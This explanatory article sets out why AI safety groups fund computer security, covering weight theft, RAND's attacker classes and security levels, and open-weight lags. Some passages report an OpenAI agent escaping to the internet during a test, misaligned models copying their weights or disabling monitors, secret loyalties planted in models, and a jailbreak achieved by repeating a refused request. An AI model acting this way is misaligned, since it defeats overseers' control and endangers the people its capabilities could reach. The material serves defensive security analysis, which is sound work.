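# Why AI safety organisations invest in computer security, and which problems they put first

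## What has to be protected, and the security terms needed to discuss it

AI security is the practice of protecting artificial intelligence systems, and the data, machines and know-how that go into them, against theft, tampering and disruption. Much of it is ordinary computer security applied to a new kind of target. Companies that build AI have the usual commercial reasons to invest in it. Organisations that worry most that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe have a further reason. In the talk *The AI Security Landscape*, Lahav and Nevo say that "you can't be safe if you're not secure", because anyone who gets hold of a model can remove many of its safeguards fairly easily.

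Four kinds of organisation do this work. Philanthropic funders supply money, and helped to pay for *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues. Research institutes study how attackers might succeed and what would stop them. For example, the American non-profit RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts about the theft of AI models. Government institutes, such as the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States, test models and help to write standards. Developers own most of what an attacker would want, and only they can put most of the protection in place. Those that train models at or near the highest capability of the day are called frontier developers.

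### From raw data to a running service

The data used to train a large language model, the type of system behind a chatbot, needs protection from both theft and tampering. The developer collects text, much of it from the public web or commercial suppliers, and adds examples and ratings that people have written for the purpose. A thief would mostly want the parts that nobody else can download. Tampering is easier than theft because a saboteur can alter web pages that the developer will later collect, which requires no break-in. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, lists this among the attacks it calls data poisoning.

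Algorithmic insights, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define as the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, also need protection. An insight may take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement or only a few sentences to explain. Insights can be found in code, design documents, chat messages and people's heads. A thief would still need chips, data and engineers to exploit an insight, but could then apply it to more than one model. Records of past experiments need protection too, because a rival could learn from them which ideas had worked and which had failed. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) puts experiment trackers, dashboards and logs in a category of their own.

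Training takes place in specialised data centres. Frontier developers use clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. An attacker might want to sabotage a training run or use the machines for their own purposes. RAND describes flaws in Ray, a software framework used by many leading AI companies, that let attackers compromise models, reach sensitive data and divert computing power to mining cryptocurrency.

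Training produces the model itself, stored as files of numbers called weights. The developer loads them onto servers and sells access through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to the model and receive its answers. Anyone with an account can then reach the model. Some attackers want other users' data or want to stop the service. Others want free use of expensive chips. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes how a server left without authentication lets a stranger use its computing power, copy or poison the models on it and, with some tools, run arbitrary code on the machine. The model's answers are also valuable because a competitor can train another model on them, which is called distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that American agencies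 accused six China-based firms of doing this.

Some weaknesses along this path could occur at any software company, such as an exposed password or an out-of-date server, while others arise from the way models learn. NIST catalogues attacks that exploit learning itself and leaves attacks on the surrounding platforms to conventional cybersecurity. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026) identifies 31 classes of vulnerability in generative AI, most of them fundamentally different from traditional software flaws. A developer could therefore do well in a conventional security audit and still be vulnerable to poisoned data.

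### Why the weights matter so much

Weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. With ordinary software and hardware, they are enough to run the model, and nearly everything the developer spent on it went into producing them. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights avoids these costs but still needs chips to run the model. RAND put the cost of running it at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, but may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

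Copying also leaves the original in place, so a company may not notice that its weights have been taken, and it cannot get the copy back. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites concern a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French developer Mistral in 2024.

The defender's main advantage is the size of the weights, which take up terabytes for a frontier model. No employee can memorise them or read them out over the phone, and exfiltration (moving them out without authorisation) takes time. A single terabyte takes about 22 hours of uninterrupted transfer over a connection of 100 megabits per second, which is long enough for somebody watching the network to notice. IAPS calls weights "uniquely defensible" for this reason. Algorithmic insights lack this protection. Participants in a workshop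 held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which today's language models are built on, could leak through an overheard phone call.

The size of the weights offers only limited protection, though, because a terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive. There are also usually other copies besides the one on the main server. RAND mentions backups, researchers' temporary copies and files left over from training, any of which may exist without the security team's knowledge. The developer also cannot keep the weights offline, because customers expect to use the model over the internet at any hour.

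Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Models released this way are called open-weight models. Guarding a copy of the weights against theft is then pointless, but a user may still want to be sure that nobody has altered it.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

That last worry belongs to a different branch of security from theft. Specialists traditionally distinguish three aims of security. OpenSSF's *CIA Triad*, a glossary entry from an open-source software foundation, defines confidentiality as preserving authorised restrictions on who may see information, integrity as guarding against its improper modification or destruction, and availability as ensuring timely and reliable access to it.

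For an AI developer, confidentiality fails when an outsider copies the weights. Integrity fails when an attacker adds doctored examples to the training data and the finished model misbehaves in response to a trigger the attacker chose. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. Availability fails when an attacker sends requests that take the service an unusual amount of time and energy to process, so that other customers wait or get no response. NIST calls this an energy-latency attack and notes that the attacker only needs to be able to query the model.

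These aims can conflict. Isolating a model protects its weights, but a commercial model has to stay reachable. Researchers have given the aims unequal attention. RAND's study of weights covers only their theft or copying, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also concentrate on confidentiality. A developer that followed both studies could still release a model that someone had tampered with.

### How attackers get in

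Before choosing defences, a security team needs to decide what it is protecting, from whom, and which routes an attacker could take. The answers make up its threat model, and each route is called an attack vector. RAND lists 38 vectors for stealing model weights alone. It also sorts attackers into five classes and matches a level of protection to each.

An insider threat is harm from someone who already has legitimate access. The person may be disgruntled, have taken a bribe, or have applied for the job in order to steal. RAND's experts disagreed about how feasible many attacks were but generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. The term now also covers software, because an AI agent with an employee's permissions can do the same damage as an employee.

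A zero-day is a software flaw that its maker does not yet know about and has therefore had zero days to fix, so installing every update gives no protection against it. States have an advantage in obtaining zero-days. Lahav and Nevo give the example of China, where the law obliges anyone with a presence in the country to report newly found flaws quickly to the government. This gives the government more flaws than any single organisation could find by itself, and Lahav and Nevo say it passes them on to its own hackers.

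Side channels are physical traces that a computer gives off while it works, such as radio emissions, sound or changes in power use. An attacker who measures them can sometimes infer what the machine is processing. Public researchers learned in 1985 that they could do this with electromagnetic emissions, but Lahav and Nevo point out that several governments had been doing it since the Second World War. According to RAND, the CIA once used microphones in an office below the embassy to pick up the emanations of an Egyptian cipher machine. Many specialists think it impractical to copy a whole set of weights this way because so little data escapes, but an encryption key is very short, and stealing the key may be enough.

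In a supply-chain attack, the attacker reaches the target through hardware, software or services that the target gets from others. IAPS worries about tampering with cables, cooling equipment and power systems before they are installed in a data centre. AI developers have already faced a software supply-chain attack. Attackers replaced one component of a pre-release version of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models, with a malicious package and extracted sensitive data from the machines of people who had installed that version.

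An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a sensitive system and the outside world. It is a strong defence, but people still have to carry files across it. RAND cites a study by the security company ESET that identified 17 malware frameworks, over 15 years, that used USB devices to reach air-gapped networks. Air-gapped networks are also sometimes connected by mistake. One of RAND's experts put the number of unintended communications at about 300 a year for classified government networks whose operators test for leaks. An air gap suits training and storing a commercial model better than selling access to it, because customers must be able to connect to the copy they use.

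Confidential computing uses hardware that keeps data encrypted or isolated even while a chip is calculating with it, and that can prove to an outside party which code is running. Ordinary encryption protects a file on a disk or on its way across a network, but a chip normally has to decrypt the data before it can calculate with it, and other software on the machine, or its administrator, may then be able to read it. LeftoverLocals, a flaw made public in January 2024, allowed a malicious program to extract data from a graphics processor's memory, possibly including weights. With confidential computing, a developer that rents computers from a cloud company has less need to trust the company's staff.

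### "AI safety" and "AI security"

All these terms assume an adversary, but much safety engineering does not. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) distinguish safety from security by intent. They define safety as an AI system's capacity to avoid causing unintended harm, and security as its resilience against deliberate attack. They illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. To catch accidental errors, the sender attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and the receiver recomputes it and compares. The checksum is useless against someone who alters the message deliberately, because they can compute a new one to match. To defeat a forger, the sender has to compute the number with a secret key that the forger lacks.

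*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) adds that safety work has traditionally protected the world from the system, while security work has protected the system from malicious outsiders. The two fields also treat likelihood differently. Given enough past data, an engineer can estimate how often an accidental fault will occur, and may accept one that occurs once in a million uses. But an attacker who controls the conditions that trigger the same fault can trigger it every time.

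Qi and colleagues use jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its rules, to show how this leads people to judge the same event differently. Critics at the time said that a jailbroken model's bomb-making advice was too naive to be of practical use, so the safety problem was slight. A security specialist would say that the guardrail had failed regardless of the quality of the advice, and that the failure would matter more as models improved.

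Many people use "AI safety" and "AI security" almost interchangeably, partly for historical reasons. "AI safety" spread from the mid-2000s among people who worried about future machines more capable than humans, and to them it meant protecting humanity from such machines. As the list of recognised dangers grew, the term widened to include them. Lin and colleagues note that the International AI Safety Report of 2025 counted the prevention of malicious use as part of safety. Some security specialists instead treat safety as part of security. Lahav and Nevo want "AI security" to cover the use of AI for attack and defence as well as the protection of AI systems. The British government's AI Safety Institute had been renamed the AI Security Institute by March 2025.

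The ambiguity can affect both funding and regulation. Qi and colleagues point out that a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems expressly excluded research on securing those systems against adversaries. They also fear that when academics ask for "AI safety" regulation and mean it to cover security, policymakers who read the phrase narrowly will leave security out.

AI agents make safety and security even harder to separate. Pardesi and Dey (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, report that an OpenAI agent exploited a zero-day, a previously unknown flaw, to reach the internet during a cybersecurity test. If no person intended the escape, it was a safety failure by Lin and colleagues' definition. But the obvious remedies, tighter isolation and closer monitoring, are the ones a security team would use against a human intruder.

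## Deciding whether security work reduces the risk from advanced AI

A developer that keeps intruders out protects its own revenue. A funder who cares about catastrophe needs to know whether this also makes anyone else safer. The case that it does has five premises:

1. Capable AI models can cause great harm.
2. Safeguards against that harm hold only while the developer controls the model's weights and its training.
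3. Strong actors, above all states, will try to take or alter the model.
4. Developers' present defences would fail against them.
5. Extra effort can change that.

The conclusion depends on all five conditions. If capable models were harmless, theft would only be a commercial loss, and if no defence could stop the attackers, a funder should spend the money elsewhere. Funding security work also makes sense only if developers would not make the same effort without the funder.

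### How the argument developed

Zabel and Muehlhauser (2019) made an early version of this case in *Information security careers for GCR reduction*. They worked on global catastrophic risks (GCRs) at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, but were not writing on its behalf. They expected states and others to steal from leading AI projects, and feared that a malicious or careless thief might be the first to deploy a transformative AI system. They also feared that theft could intensify races between projects, leaving too little time for testing and for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Their interest was partly practical, because Open Philanthropy had been looking for a full-time security expert since February 2018 and had not found one.

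Zabel and Muehlhauser said little about why states would attack or why ordinary defences would fail. Ladish and Heim addressed both questions in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (2022). Ladish worked on security at Anthropic and Heim on AI policy at the research organisation GovAI. They gave states three motives: military advantage, industrial espionage, and the belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, would be strategically decisive. A state that believed this would act on it even if it were wrong. They argued that defence is hard because attackers have so many components to exploit. The paper on the language model GPT-3 had 31 authors, and each developer has a laptop and needs some access to the models. The Linux kernel, one component among many, contains over 20 million lines of code. They also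 added two new targets, the developers' suppliers and AI governance researchers who might know about unreleased systems.

By 2023 the argument had reached careers advice. That year 80,000 Hours, a charity that helps people choose careers with a large social benefit, published *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths*.

In these early versions the attacker was a person or a state. *Part 1 direct help with AI info and computer security*, which draws on Ladish and Heim, adds the AI system itself. It states that a system is safe in practice only if it is aligned, cannot discover flaws in the computers around it, and cannot be stolen. 80,000 Hours' *AI security*, a career profile from 2026, treats AI systems as a class of attacker in their own right. It also makes verifying international agreements a main purpose of security work. Zabel and Muehlhauser had mentioned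 verification only as a research topic, suggesting that cryptography might let rival projects prove to each other how they were using their computing power.

### Three routes to catastrophe

The 2026 profile describes three ways in which weak security could lead to catastrophe. The most familiar involves outside attackers, who could use a stolen model to cripple infrastructure or create weapons. To prepare for seizing power, they could also tamper with a model to give it secret loyalties, so that it covertly serves them.

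An AI system could also exploit weak security itself. A misaligned model (one that pursues goals its users did not intend) might copy its weights to computers outside its developer's control or disable the software that monitors it. 80,000 Hours points out that such a model might have broader access than any single employee and act faster than people could intervene. This reason for investing in security would hold even if there were no foreign spies. Models can get past their containment, as the OpenAI agent did when it reached the internet during a test.

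The last way security work could reduce the risk is by helping governments verify agreements. Two governments might both prefer to stop racing to build advanced AI, but neither will stop if it cannot confirm what the other is building. Secure chips could let them check, provided the checks still work against a government that has a motive to cheat and a national intelligence service to help it.

A funder can accept one route and reject another. For example, someone who thinks states will always break in may still want to pay for containing AI systems, and someone who thinks misalignment is unlikely may still want to protect the weights. 80,000 Hours also concedes that success on the first two routes would not be enough, since people could still race to build a secure, aligned system or use one to seize power.

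### How much harm a stolen model could do

The evidence that models can cause great harm is strongest for hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic delayed the release of its model Mythos, which the company said had found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. 80,000 Hours notes that people dispute the precise risks, and that AI may not help attackers more than it helps defenders.

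Weapons are a harder case. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, says the risk depends on how much a lack of knowledge holds attackers back, and on how much of that knowledge a model can supply. He cites an experiment in which two physicists designed a plausible nuclear weapon from published literature alone. Nuclear material is much harder to get than the design, so knowledge is not the main obstacle. Many of the starting materials for chemical and biological weapons are easy to get, but the laboratory technique is difficult, so a model that could teach it might make more difference. Rescorla mentions some evidence that models already answer questions about biological lab technique better than experts do. The first premise therefore looks sound for hacking, plausible for chemical and biological weapons, and weak for nuclear weapons.

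One objection to the second premise, that safeguards depend on control of the weights, is that safeguards fail anyway. Rescorla calls them only modestly effective even on models that the developer hosts, and describes a continuing arms race between attack and defence. But when someone finds a new jailbreak, the developer can repair a hosted model and cannot repair a stolen copy. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, explains that monitoring, filtering and banning users all require control over access to the model. A stolen copy keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, but a thief can often undo that training. AISI did not need to undo it in the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro. When the model refused a hacking task, the testers repeated the request a few times until it complied.

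### Whether rivals need to steal

Little of the research that has advanced AI seems to have spread by espionage. Researchers publish papers, speak at conferences and change employers, so a critic can conclude that rivals will catch up whether or not AI developers secure their servers.

This is a good reason not to spend much on guarding ideas that many people already know. It is less convincing for weights, which spare a thief the cost of a training run and may belong to an unreleased model. States have stolen technology on a large scale before. Ladish and Heim cite Chinese hackers who targeted more than 100 American drone companies between 2011 and 2013 and stole designs.

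Developers can also lose legitimate ways of catching up. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the United States has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies and American developers have strengthened their defences against distillation. If those measures work, theft becomes more attractive to a developer that is falling behind.

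### Whether developers would protect themselves anyway

The objection that a company will protect a model it has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on, without a charity's encouragement, is partly right. Some large technology companies have invested heavily in security without being paid to do so for the sake of AI safety. A commenter under Ladish and Heim's post, who had worked at two of the largest, said that both ran custom firmware on most of their hardware and employed large teams to search for flaws.

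A company acting on commercial motives will protect its models less than safety requires, because it considers its own losses but not everyone else's. It can insure itself against lost revenue, but that insurance would not help the victims of an attack that used its stolen model. It may also reasonably decide that stopping a determined state from stealing the model would cost more than the model is worth to the company.

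Companies with commercial reasons to invest in security have sometimes failed at the basics. Ladish and Heim describe the theft of data from Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, and the hijacking of prominent Twitter accounts in 2020. Both attacks may have been carried out by teenagers, who appear to have relied more on tricking people than on advanced technology. These examples are several years old and neither company was a frontier developer, so they are weak evidence about any particular developer today. Ladish later gave a talk titled *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, though he added that he thought the problem could be solved with some work.

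The objection is most useful for showing funders where outside money would be redundant. A grant that buys a rich developer better password protection probably replaces money the developer would have spent itself. 80,000 Hours describes security as a crowded market in which very few firms work on containing AI systems or defending against states. It says roles doing conventional cybersecurity with AI tools are useful but much less neglected.

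### Whether extra effort would help

Specialists disagree about whether any defence can stop the most capable states. One commenter on Ladish and Heim's post treats this as an untested hypothesis. If nobody could secure the development of AGI, many plans for making AGI safe would also fail, so even a negative answer would be useful.

Computer security might also become much easier. *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* (2024) argues that developers could use trusted AI models to reduce the risk from insiders. If so, a funder might wait for better tools instead of paying for security work now. But the argument does not cover the possibility that these models are themselves scheming against the developer. Waiting also leaves today's models exposed.

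Security could also do harm through secrecy. AISI points out that some kinds of safety research need access to a model's weights, so a developer that keeps the weights secret prevents outsiders from doing it. If only a few companies can inspect or run the most capable systems, those companies also gain power over everyone else. In 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI*, Tantum Collins presents information security as a rare AI issue that unifies everyone, but that agreement may not extend to these side effects.

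However, developers can protect a model's weights and still let outsiders inspect the model. The British and American government institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared a Chinese model with closed American models whose safeguards had been switched off for testing. Outsiders could therefore measure the closed models' capabilities without anyone publishing the weights. Such access helps government testers much more than it helps university researchers. It also does little about concentrated power, because whoever guards the model still decides how to use it. A funder worried about that could make grants conditional on the developer admitting independent inspectors.

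Security's effect on racing is harder to judge. A developer has less reason to spend a billion dollars training a model if rivals can steal it as soon as it is finished, so good security could encourage the developer to go faster. Zabel and Muehlhauser gave the opposing argument in a footnote. A project with a comfortable lead has less reason to rush, and its leaders will probably invest more in safety checks if they are confident that nobody will steal the technology in the meantime. Anthropic's delay of Mythos fits their argument. The company used the time to help a small number of partners find and repair flaws in critical infrastructure, and a thief with a copy of the model could have exploited those flaws first. But one case does not show how developers generally behave. The benefit of security depends on the developer, because a reckless one can use the protection to race rather than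 to take time for safety checks.

### What open-weight models leave to protect

If an open-weight model will soon match a closed one, preventing theft of the closed model only delays a thief's access to similar capabilities. The gap between open and closed models gives an estimate of that delay. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI had earlier estimated three months. Both estimates use an index that combines results from many tests into one score.

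On average, anyone can download a model of similar ability four months after a closed model's release, so preventing a theft on release day would delay the thief's access to that level of ability by four months. If the developer had kept the model in-house for two months before release, preventing a theft at the start of that period would delay access by six months. Preventing the theft of a closed model released more than four months ago would typically cause no delay.

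The four-month figure is a rough average. Epoch's uncertainty range for the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 runs from about 148 to 159 points, which is wider than the average gap of 8 points between open and closed models. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones, though it warns that the outside companies hosting open models for private tests may degrade them and so inflate the gap. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

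A model's general score also matters less here than the abilities that could do serious damage. On AISI's short hacking tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Open-weight models had lagged by six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts a later model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

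The two government institutes found a much larger gap between open and closed models in the most dangerous capabilities. They asked Kimi K3, then about to become an open-weight model, to build a working attack from each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program they like on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 achieved it for none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable closed models averaged 20. This gap can't be expressed as a lag in months, because the open model had not yet reached the ability at all on this test. Kimi K3 did, however, complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders.

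Rescorla, by contrast, argues that because capable open models are already widely available, restricting them will not prevent misuse, and society should concentrate on limiting the damage. This seems right for ordinary criminals. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices, so few criminals would need to steal a model from a frontier developer. Theft makes more sense for attackers who need capabilities that open models do not yet have.

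The lag also depends partly on security. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that it could grow to nine months if developers succeed in limiting distillation. Chinese developers dispute that their progress comes from distillation, but to the extent that it does, weak protection helps explain why the lag is so short today. Arguing from the current lag that protection is pointless wrongly treats the lag as fixed.

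What preventing theft buys therefore varies from model to model:

| Model | Benefit of preventing theft of its weights |
|---|---|
| Open-weight models already match it | Almost none |
| On sale and ahead of open-weight models | About four months on average, and perhaps more for advanced hacking |
| Finished but not yet released | The same lag, plus the time until release |
| Has a dangerous ability that no open-weight developer reproduces or chooses to release | Lasts for as long as that remains true |

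A lag of a few months can be valuable if defenders use it. AISI describes it as preparation time, when people with access to the best closed models can strengthen their systems before similar abilities become available without safeguards. The lag helps most with software flaws, which are fixed for good once everyone installs the repair. It helps less when a defence takes years to build, as new protection against biological weapons might.

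A four-month lead could also matter more if the stolen model can do AI research. The thief could use it to develop a better model and might still be ahead when an open-weight equivalent of the original appeared. Defenders would have no warning if a state copied such a model in secret, whereas an open release is public and AISI can test the model.

The open-weight objection applies only to theft. A developer whose model is no better than one anyone can download still needs to stop attackers from giving the model secret loyalties, especially if governments or other companies rely on it. The developer also has to keep the model from escaping its controls.

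## Choosing which attackers to defend against

Stopping a foreign intelligence agency costs far more than stopping a hobbyist, and the measures involved slow down research, so a developer has to decide which attackers it intends to keep out. *Securing AI Model Weights*, published by RAND in 2024, sorts attackers into five classes, lists the routes by which they could steal a model's weights, and estimates which class could use which route. It then uses these estimates to define five levels of protection. Once a developer has decided which attackers to defend against, it can compare its own defences with the matching level.

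### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls its classes operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5, and defines each by the resources behind a single operation:

| Class | Typical attackers | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own hacking infrastructure |
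| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
| OC4 | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers, such as intercepting communications |
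| OC5 | The most capable states, pursuing their top priorities | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access developed over decades |

RAND puts insiders, such as a disgruntled senior researcher, in OC3 with criminal syndicates because it judged that stopping each takes a similar investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. Such an insider has much less money and hacking skill than a syndicate, but already has access to sensitive systems.

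The classes describe operations, so the same state can run both OC4 and OC5 operations. RAND thinks that the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. Leaked documents give some support to the first figure. According to the Washington Post, they show that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. Few states could afford an OC5 operation. North Korea reportedly spends between $400 million and $800 million on all its cyber operations, which is less than the maximum budget for one OC5 operation. A developer worried about a particular state should therefore ask how high its model would rank among that state's targets.

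The budgets can also make states look weaker than they are, because a state can reuse tools it already has. A way of taking over a computer through the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop but very little to use again, although each use risks exposing it. A defender who counts the full $500,000 for every attack could wrongly conclude that nobody would use the tool on a minor target.

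### Nine kinds of route to the weights

RAND sorts its 38 attack vectors into nine categories. It included a vector if it found a successful real attack that used it, if most of the experts who commented thought such an attack was likely to emerge, or if several experts reported attacks that had never become public. RAND found successful real attacks for most of the vectors.

The first category is running unauthorised code, which means getting a machine to carry out the attacker's instructions, often through a software flaw. In Operation Triangulation, hackers used four zero-days to spy on the iPhones of employees at the security company Kaspersky.

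An attacker can also use someone else's credentials, such as a password or an encryption key. In 2012, hackers stole Dropbox users' credentials with a password that a Dropbox employee had also used on LinkedIn, where it had leaked.

A more ambitious attacker can undermine the access control system itself, which determines who gets in. DigiNotar issued digital certificates, which browsers use to check that a website is genuine. In 2011, intruders broke into the company and issued false certificates, which exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranian users.

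Attackers can sometimes bypass the main security system. Uber kept backups of its user data in a less secure environment than the one that ran its service, and attackers took the data from there. Attackers could steal a model's weights in the same way, from a forgotten copy.

The fifth category covers attacks specific to AI. One such attack targeted MathGPT, an application that used the language model GPT-3 to turn users' questions into code. The attacker wrote a question that made the model produce code they had chosen, and so gained access to the application's environment variables, settings where programs often keep secret keys.

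RAND classes side channels, wiretaps and ways across an air gap as nontrivial access to data or networks. The CIA's eavesdropping on the Egyptian cipher machine is an example. Such attacks have since become cheaper. Researchers using $3,000 of equipment have extracted decryption keys from outside a room by measuring electrical emanations.

Attackers can also gain physical access without spending much. Some posed as overnight janitors and installed keystroke recorders on computers at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank's London office, as part of an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds.

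The best-known supply-chain attack began in 2019 and is named after SolarWinds, a company whose software helps businesses manage their networks. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, describes the attack step by step. A group believed to work for Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into companies that resell Microsoft products and used their access to enter customers' networks. There it exploited a flaw in Microsoft's login system to collect usernames and passwords. It probably got into SolarWinds the same way, and then tampered with the system that assembles programmers' code into a finished product. The programmers still saw their own code while the company sent customers an altered version.

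About 18,000 organisations installed the update. The attackers chose more than 200 of them to break into further, including Microsoft and the Pentagon, and had about 14 months of access before anyone noticed. The operation combined several of RAND's categories, as large attacks often do.

The last category is human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and placing agents. Ana Montes, whom Cuba recruited because she opposed American policy towards Central America, spied for it inside the American intelligence community for well over a decade. Recruiters can also hide who they work for. RAND gives the example of an employee who thinks AI progress should be slower. A foreign agent could present the theft to that employee as a way to slow it.

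### Which attackers can use which routes

To estimate who could carry out each attack, RAND asked its experts to score each attack vector from 1 to 5. It then showed them draft scores, invited objections, and held workshops where they could debate one another. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the published scores are a rough centre of opinion, not an average. RAND disregarded any opinion that contradicted known attacks, such as a claim that a class of attacker could not do something it had already done.

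A score of 1 means that one operation has at most a 20% chance of success. Each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means a chance above 80%. The scores for human intelligence were:

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribing or persuading an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extorting an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a trained candidate in a job | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
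| Gaining financial or legal leverage over the company | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Getting the company's leaders to approve access | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The scores estimate how likely the most capable attacker in each class is to succeed against an average technology company with only basic protection. An attack succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker never gets them. A score of 4 for bribery therefore doesn't mean that a criminal syndicate has a 60–80% chance of stealing a frontier model.

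The scores also help to decide where each defence belongs. A defence against an attack first appears at the level matching the weakest attacker class that scores above 1 for that attack. Bribery reaches 4 at OC3, so defences against it belong at SL3. Leverage over the company first scores above 1 at OC4, which is why RAND recommends vetting investors only from SL4. Eight of the 38 vectors follow this pattern, scoring 1 for the three weakest classes and higher for OC4 or OC5. A developer that has planned only for criminals may have no defence against any of the eight.

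This rule treats a score of 1 as infeasible, although that score allows up to a 20% chance of success. If each attempt has a 10% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 65%. A developer that expects repeated attacks might therefore want some defences earlier than the rule suggests.

### Five levels of protection

Each security level is meant to withstand the attacker class with the same number, and it includes everything required at the levels below it. RAND worked out the details with its experts, because the scores alone could not reflect how defences interact or how much redundancy they need.

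| Level | Attacker withstood | What the defence looks like | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Standard cloud services, commercial security products and more than a password to log in | Almost any competent attacker |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort (OC2) | Industry best practice throughout, with weights kept only on servers and outsiders testing the system | Insiders and organised criminals |
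| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Few people with access to the weights, software that makes copying them difficult, and two independent layers of defence | States with many zero-days or agents placed as employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading states (OC4) | Weights on isolated machines, hardware limits on outgoing data, and four independent layers | The few operations to which a leading state gives top priority |
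| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | Weights on a completely isolated network or inside specially built hardware, with eight independent layers | Some of those same operations, and perhaps most of them |

An independent layer is one that should still hold if every other layer has failed. Defending against a state with a large stock of zero-days takes more layers, because the state can expect to break through several.

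The security levels offer less assurance than the table may suggest. RAND says that SL1 to SL4 will "likely" stop the attackers they are meant for, but only that someone "could plausibly" claim this for SL5. In 2024 it judged that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. RAND intended the levels as a rough guide for security teams, not as a certification standard.

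### An example: fifty people who can read the weights

Suppose a developer has finished but not released a model that is unusually good at hacking. The weights are encrypted and stored on well-guarded servers, but fifty researchers can open the files as part of their work.

The developer first chooses which attackers to defend against. RAND's security levels match defences to attackers, but RAND gives no rule for how much security a model needs. Open-weight models are mostly enough for ordinary criminals, but a state might want a more capable one. A leading state can run more than 100 standard operations a year, and one of them could plausibly target this model, so the developer aims for SL4. It would need SL5 if it thought the model would be among a state's top few targets.

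Next, the developer works out the strongest attacker it could stop on each route. Suppose its network and building could withstand OC4 attackers and its suppliers could withstand OC3, but nothing prevents a researcher from copying the files, so the human route can withstand only OC2. The developer is then at SL2. Its level depends on the weakest route, not the average of the four, because an attacker can choose the easiest one.

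Encryption doesn't change this, because the system has to decrypt the files for any researcher entitled to read them. That researcher, or a hacker using the researcher's login, can then copy the decrypted version. Neither stronger encryption nor more guards at the data centre would raise the developer above SL2.

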